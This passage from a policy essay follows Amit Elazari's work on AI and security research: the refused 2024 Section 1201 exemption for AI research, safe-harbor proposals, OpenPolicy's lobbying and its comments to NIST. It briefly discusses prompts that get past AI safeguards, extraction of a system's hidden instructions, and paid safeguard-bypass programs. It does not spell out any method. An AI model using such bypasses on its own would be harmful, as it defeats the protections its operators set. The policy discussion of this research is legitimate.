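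Kevin Li, representing the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Office must consult, asked whether a prompt designed to get past an AI system's safeguards would violate Section 1201. David Taylor, for the DVD group, thought it would not. Geiger thought it would if the prompt gave access to protected material. He said that if the Office disagreed, it would be excellent to have that in writing.

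### Why the exemption failed

Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing the exemption on October 18, 2024. The Librarian of Congress adopted all her recommendations a week later, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

Perlmutter accepted much of the supporters' case. She called the research socially important and thought it probably did not infringe copyright. She considered only generative AI that runs on its operator's servers, because the research that supporters described as obstructed involved online services such as ChatGPT. She also pointed out that the permission clause in the draft text was a problem, since a researcher who has the operator's permission does not need an exemption.

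Supporters then had to prove that Section 1201 was holding the research back. Perlmutter thought the obstacle was the operators' control of their services. An operator that dislikes a project can close the researcher's account, and an exemption would not reopen it. She based this partly on the supporters' own evidence, quoting a paper in which Longpre and colleagues wrote that legal protection does not prevent suspensions.

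She also doubted that the research involved circumvention. Section 1201 protects a technical measure only if access to a work ordinarily requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment" with the copyright owner's authority. A password fits this definition. NTIA disagreed with Perlmutter about only one of the three kinds of measure the supporters had named.

| Measure | Perlmutter's view | NTIA's view |
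|---|---|---|
| Account requirements | Logging in with valid details does not bypass the login, even if the terms forbid the account | Agreed |
| Limits on how often a person can use the system | These require users to hold back, not to supply anything to get in | Agreed |
| Safeguards against harmful output | Countless prompts pass through them, and the system handles a prompt that defeats them like any other | A prompt that extracts the system's hidden instructions can be circumvention |

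There was also little evidence of harm. One research team had left a Chinese chatbot out of its main tests, partly because the chatbot's operator suspended accounts, but the researchers did not say that copyright law had deterred them. Midjourney, an image generator, banned a researcher who was investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted images. The researcher opened new accounts and finished the project.

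In an August 2024 letter, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) and a group of academics argued that the number of people who had signed the open letter showed that a chilling effect was highly likely. Perlmutter did not require proof of a threatened lawsuit, but she thought a claim under Section 1201 looked so weak that the lack of even one concrete example mattered. She also feared that an exemption would imply that similar research it didn't cover was illegal.

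NTIA gave more weight to what the researchers said about their fears. It added that Section 1201 could still harm researchers even when a contract banned their work, because violating the statute may carry a higher penalty than breaking a user agreement. NTIA would have granted an exemption without the permission clause. Perlmutter had serious reservations, because researchers would be using other people's servers without any right to, at the owners' expense. NTIA also asked her to read the security exemption as covering some AI research on bias. She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand it.

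These reasons answer the legal part of Elazari's argument. The obstacles she listed in her comment were mostly contract terms, such as bans on scraping and reverse engineering, and she referred the Office to the Hacking Policy Council for evidence of harm. Perlmutter's finding that contracts hold this research back is close to what Elazari had been saying about security research since 2017. Elazari's appeals to the value of testing could not change the outcome, because Perlmutter already agreed with them. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said that the refusal was not a judgment on the policy behind the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

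Elazari's point about uncertainty is stronger than the refusal suggests. A researcher may drop a project over a legal claim that would probably fail, because even a successful defense is expensive. The refusal did reduce the uncertainty a little, since researchers can now cite the Office's written view that ordinary testing of online AI services is unlikely to fall under Section 1201. This is roughly the clarification Geiger had requested. Courts can still disagree, and the Office's view doesn't protect researchers from claims under a contract or the CFAA.

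The refusal also left the question of AI inside physical products unresolved. At the hearing, Michael Ayers, representing the Blu-ray group, had imagined someone testing whether a disc player's picture-sharpening tool treated people of different races differently. Geiger called this a "terrific example" of what the exemption should allow. Encryption on a disc player is the kind of lock that Section 1201 was written for, so an exemption might make a difference to such testing. But supporters gave no example of actual research on such devices, and Perlmutter left the devices out of her analysis.

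### Safe harbors from AI companies

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues made a proposal, citing Elazari's work, that asked AI developers for a legal safe harbor like those in bug bounties and a technical one that would protect researchers from losing their accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could vet the researchers, so that a company could not simply shut out its critics. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre described the plan as a voluntary commitment and said that some researchers also fear hurting their chances of getting a job at these companies.

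The technical promise goes beyond the safe harbor that Elazari had designed for security research. Testing an online chatbot requires continued access from the company, whereas someone who buys a router can take it apart at home without the maker's cooperation. Longpre's plan therefore suits AI services better than a promise not to sue, and it addresses the problem that Perlmutter later said an exemption could not solve. But it depends on companies' voluntary consent, which Elazari thought unrealistic. Longpre also had doubts, telling the hearing that the industry could not regulate itself in the public interest.

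The open letter that Englund searched was part of this campaign. ARVA, a non-profit that helped write it, summarized the letter's demands as basic protections and fairer access for good-faith research. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws.

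Companies were slow to protect outside researchers. OpenAI widened its existing safe harbor to include some research on model safety after seeing a draft of Longpre's proposal, though the scope remained unclear. In August 2024 Anthropic began inviting selected researchers, through HackerOne, to look for ways around its models' safeguards, with rewards of up to $15,000. Elazari had suggested starting with similar private programs, but to look for bias rather than dangerous outputs. In February 2025 Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

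Bounty platforms then took up the idea. On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard framework for authorizing tests of AI systems, alongside its separate statement for security research. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the framework builds on the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, which covers only security research. Each AI company must still agree to use the framework, and a promise of legal protection alone would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

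A new Section 1201 rulemaking has begun, for exemptions that will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the contested and new requests into ten classes, and supporters' first comments are due on December 7, 2026. The overview does not give the subject of every class, so it is unclear from it whether anyone has asked again for an exemption for AI research. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the security research exemption, and the Register intends to recommend renewing it. If it is renewed, researchers who look for security flaws in AI systems could keep relying on it until 2030.

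## Policy work at Intel and OpenPolicy

Elazari was running OpenPolicy, a company about a year old, when she testified to the Copyright Office in April 2024. She had come from Intel, where she worked in government relations. Her profiles give two job titles there. Head of cybersecurity policy is probably the later one, because she was using it in March 2023, shortly before she left. According to the biography published with her *Policy Intelligence* (2023), she shaped Intel's security policy worldwide and presented it to governments. Her own biographies also list her as chair of the cybersecurity committee of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, and, in 2023, of the public policy committee of the Open Source Security Foundation.

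It is hard to tell which of Intel's positions were Elazari's, because policy staff at large companies mostly write in the company's name. On March 2, 2023, the day the Biden administration published its national cybersecurity strategy, she welcomed it in *The National Cybersecurity Strategy*, a post on Intel's policy blog. She praised its emphasis on cooperation between companies and government, and added that a secure supply chain starts with semiconductors, which Intel makes.

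The strategy's most contested proposal was to make software companies liable for insecure products and to stop those with market power from using contracts to escape that liability. The proposal was close to the subject of her thesis, but she didn't mention it. Intel also ships software, and its company blog was an unlikely place to argue that Intel should be liable for insecure products.

Elazari also kept working on bug bounties at Intel, now for a company that receives the reports. She discussed bug bounties and new policy proposals on disclosure in *Policy Momentum in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, an SC Media podcast episode. The episode's reading list included Intel's bounty project.

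### What OpenPolicy sells

Elazari announced her plans for OpenPolicy in April 2023 at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event. Her co-founder, David Uzan, is the chief technology officer and previously held the same post at Blazepod, a fitness technology company, according to The Org's *David Uzan*. According to company text on the website of Alice, an AI safety vendor and OpenPolicy partner, unnamed "leading venture firms" back OpenPolicy. Intel is also an OpenPolicy partner, and its investment arm co-hosted a party with OpenPolicy in 2024, but neither fact shows that Intel invested.

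The idea came from what Elazari had seen at Intel. In an interview with the technology broadcaster theCUBE (2024), she gave the example of laws requiring data to stay in its home country. Large cloud companies had policy staff who saw these laws coming two or three years ahead, which gave the companies time to design compliant "sovereign cloud" services. A startup without such staff might learn of the requirement from a customer it was about to lose.

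OpenPolicy launched its software at the 2024 RSA Conference. The software collects proposed laws, regulations and standards, and uses generative AI to pick out the ones that matter to a particular customer. Elazari said that President Biden's executive order on AI alone had led to about 50 documents. *OpenPolicy Products & Solutions for Government*, a page by the reseller Carahsoft, describes a dashboard that ranks risks and opportunities, and an AI assistant that answers policy questions with citations. Customers use the results to comply with the law, plan products and write sales material.

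The other half of the business is lobbying in groups. Elazari thinks governments prefer to hear from coalitions, so OpenPolicy brings together customers, some of them competitors, to file comments and meet officials. Her main example is the Cyber Trust Mark, a US label for the security of internet-connected consumer devices. She told theCUBE that, despite opposition from LG and Samsung, the Federal Communications Commission had adopted the scope OpenPolicy wanted, which brought the label closer to Europe's Cyber Resilience Act.

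That would be an impressive result for a company less than a year old. But agencies receive many comments on a rule like this, so the commission could have adopted one side's position without being persuaded by OpenPolicy in particular. The second success she mentioned is easier to count. About 10 of the first 68 companies to sign a federal "Secure by Design" pledge in May 2024 came from OpenPolicy's network. Because the pledge is voluntary, this shows that OpenPolicy can recruit companies but doesn't show that it can change a rule.

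One of the interviewers also said that Elazari had testified before Congress, but did not name a hearing. The interviewer may have meant the Copyright Office hearing three weeks earlier, since that office is part of the Library of Congress.

### The comments to NIST

Biden's order gave much of the work on AI testing to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that writes technical standards but cannot pass laws. Its documents still matter because other agencies build them into contracts and companies adopt them voluntarily. When NIST asked for advice, OpenPolicy (2024) replied on February 2 with a ten-page document signed by Elazari.

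Her central argument concerns controls, the individual safeguards that a standard requires. Publishing a list of them achieves little, she wrote, unless someone can check at scale that organizations have adopted them, and documentation alone is not enough. Suppose that an agency must keep a chatbot from revealing personal data. It could write a policy that an auditor reads once a year. Elazari would have it do something more like this:

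1. The agency records the requirement in a format that software can read. NIST already had one, called OSCAL, for describing security controls and the results of checking them.
2. Monitoring software watches the chatbot while people use it and compares its behavior with the requirement.
3. If the chatbot starts to leak data, the agency gets an alert, and the failure appears in its compliance record.

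This makes sense for AI, because a model's behavior can change after an update or when someone connects it to new data, and last year's audit would not cover the change. But Elazari offered no evidence that documentation had failed. The second step is also the hard part. OSCAL standardizes how people write down a control, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a leak and build a test that detects it. That is feasible for personal data. Elazari suggested that automated measurement could also improve human rights impact assessments, but she did not explain how, and people disagree about what those assessments should measure.

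She also wanted NIST to stop treating AI and cybersecurity as separate subjects. The White House budget office was preparing a form for software suppliers to attest that they followed NIST's framework for secure development. NIST was about to revise that framework for AI, so a supplier could sign the form and be held to practices that the government already considered out of date. Separate budgets and auditors for AI would make such gaps more likely.

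NIST has since moved in this direction. It published an AI supplement to the development framework in July 2024 and a draft guide to applying its main cybersecurity framework to AI in December 2025. Elazari can't take much credit for the supplement, because Biden's order had already required it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Elazari recommended that testing combine automated tools with human testers, including both generalists and specialists in problems such as deepfakes. She asked NIST to define separate methods for security flaws and for harms such as bias, and to encourage bias bounties. She also recommended contractual safe harbors and legislation to protect invited outside testers.

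The protection she asked for covers only "those invited to test these systems", although six weeks earlier she had told the Copyright Office how valuable it was to test without a company's consent. She cited that earlier comment in a footnote, so she had probably not changed her mind, but an official who read only the NIST comments would not learn that uninvited researchers needed help.

Elazari's passage on AI agents, programs that act online without constant human direction, fits even less well with her earlier work. She listed research as a legitimate use of agents and included scraping sensitive data and scanning software for vulnerabilities among the illegitimate ones. She also called for controls on agents and disclosure of their use. Many bug bounty hunters scan for vulnerabilities, but she made no exception for people who have permission or act in good faith. A company that wanted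 to keep auditors out could quote the passage against them.

### Proposed rules as a forecast

Elazari explained her views more fully in *Attackers Move at AI Speed. Can Policy Keep Up?*, an interview on the podcast The Defender's Log. It seems to date from mid-2026, since she mentions the upcoming Black Hat conference and Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. The host, David Redekop, is from ADAMnetworks, a security company that works with OpenPolicy. He did not press her on much.

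When Redekop suggested that policy lags behind technology, Elazari replied that it is often ahead, because a proposed rule shows what regulated companies will have to buy. Attack methods change daily, but a company that wants to sell in Europe can already read the Cyber Resilience Act. She also pointed to a US law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and that could cover about 300,000 organizations by the government's early estimate. A security vendor can start building for those customers before the rule takes effect.

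The forecast's reliability depends on politics. The incident reporting law set an October 2025 deadline for a final rule, but officials were still working on the rule when she gave the interview. Biden's AI order, which she used as an example of a market-shaping policy in both 2023 and 2024, lasted less than fifteen months. A startup that had built a product around the order would have needed other customers. Elazari's advice works better for laws that a legislature has already passed, although their deadlines can also slip.

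She also expects legal risk to change which flaws companies fix first. A security team normally starts with the flaws that attackers can exploit and that would do the most damage. Elazari would also consider the legal consequences of leaving a flaw open, such as missing a regulator's deadline, and OpenPolicy is working with partners to add this information to security tools. She said that policy and legal risk strongly affects 50% to 80% of the technology used by a regulated company or public body. She gave no source for this figure, and it is best read as a sales claim because OpenPolicy sells a remedy for that risk.

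A team that ranks flaws this way may fix those the regulator will notice and leave those an attacker will use. Redekop complained in the same conversation that organizations meet every compliance requirement and still get breached. Elazari would presumably respond that the rules should be better, and she gave one example. Many standards require penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system, and she wants them to accept automated tools because these are now the best practice. Models like Mythos make the case for this much stronger than it was in 2024. But a rule that accepts automated tools also needs to state what the test must be able to find, or companies will buy the cheapest scan that qualifies.

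Elazari said that agencies such as NIST want technical advice and read what they receive, though many people assume that only large or well-connected companies can influence policy. The harder task is writing a comment that officials can turn into policy. Redekop added that, on her advice, his company had taken a security finding to the federal cybersecurity agency, which asked for details down to the network traffic. His example shows that officials are willing to hear about threats, but getting them to change a rule is harder.

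Her main request to Congress was to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Disclose.io had also supported. The law protects companies from some legal claims when they share information about cyber threats, roughly as Elazari wanted bounty terms to protect hackers. It was due to expire in September 2025, according to The Stanford Daily's *US House Committee on Homeland Security urges cybersecurity action at Stanford hearing* (2025). Elazari said in the interview that Congress had renewed it for a year, and that industry would push for a broader renewal because companies will not share what they know if it exposes them to lawsuits. Intel also supports liability protection for sharing, so large and small companies agree on this.

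### Customers and recommendations

OpenPolicy's partners and customers stand to gain from much of what Elazari recommends. Her comments to NIST include diagrams from three companies that sell AI security or governance tools, and each diagram follows a recommendation for that kind of tool.

| Company | Subject of its diagram | Recommendation before the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso Security | Security over the life of a language model | Real-time alerts and monitoring of the data that flows through language models |
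| HiddenLayer | Securing AI under NIST's risk categories | Software that detects attacks on a model without disrupting it |
| Cranium AI | Measuring a model's risk for compliance purposes | Software that lists an organization's AI systems, watches for attacks and reports on compliance |

Elazari credited the diagrams and disclosed that OpenPolicy works with companies in this field, but she did not tell NIST which of them were paying customers. Three months later, she named HiddenLayer as a customer in the interview with theCUBE.

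She has been open about the commercial purpose. She said in SiliconANGLE's *How one AI-powered platform is leveling the playing field for government policy* (2024) that if companies engage with officials, the government comes to see "a need to have those security solutions in the requirements". Alice, an OpenPolicy partner, expects insights from its testing and guardrail products to play a key role in shaping AI regulation. Another partner, SplxAI, sells automated AI red teaming, which is software that attacks an AI system to find its weaknesses, and the NIST comments recommend automated tools for this. In the 2026 interview, Redekop asked Elazari on air to help make his company's approach to security part of policy.

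Elazari's defense is that large companies already do this. In *Policy Intelligence*, she wrote that they use in-house experts, lobbyists and trade associations to steer rules toward their interests, while startups lack the means to take part and governments don't hear startups' advice. She told theCUBE that regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it, "is real". She also argued that new security technology tends to appear first in startups because they take more risks. She knows how the larger companies operate from chairing a committee at ITI.

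OpenPolicy's customers are not especially small, though the imbalance is real. SiliconANGLE reported that HiddenLayer has raised about $156 million, some of it from Microsoft's venture fund. The companies Elazari named in 2026 include Snowflake, which is listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and Wiz, which Google agreed in 2025 to buy for $32 billion. Cranium's chief executive testified to a House subcommittee in June 2025, at a hearing covered in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Microsoft, Securin and More Cyber Leaders Testify on Using AI* (2025). Few of the customers are very young companies. Elazari said in 2024 that she thought OpenPolicy had one customer at the seed stage, the first round of outside investment, though it also gave some free advice to others.

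Her defense also answers only one of the two objections. Including startups in policy discussions makes it less likely that Intel or Microsoft will write a rule to suit themselves, but it doesn't stop a group of security vendors from asking for a rule that requires security products. OpenPolicy's coalitions do not represent the agencies and companies that would have to buy those products, or the people AI systems harm, and both groups have different interests from the vendors.

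The recommendations may still be right. A company that builds monitoring software may know best what monitoring can do, and NIST should ask it. But the company is a poor judge of whether monitoring is worth the price, and Elazari's comments include no independent test of the tools and no estimate of their cost. NIST would need both before recommending the tools. Her requests for safe harbors and bias bounties deserve less suspicion, because the three companies with diagrams have no obvious product to sell in either area and she argued for both measures years before she had customers.

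OpenPolicy also has its own interests. Its software is worth more when rules are numerous and hard to follow, although Elazari has argued for making US and European rules more alike, which would reduce confusion. The company also sells to the institutions it lobbies. Carahsoft's *Real-Time Policy Intelligence Built for Government Agencies* markets the platform to public bodies as a way to plan budgets and purchases around coming policy. An agency that bought it would be using software from a company whose other customers want to influence the same policies and win the same contracts.
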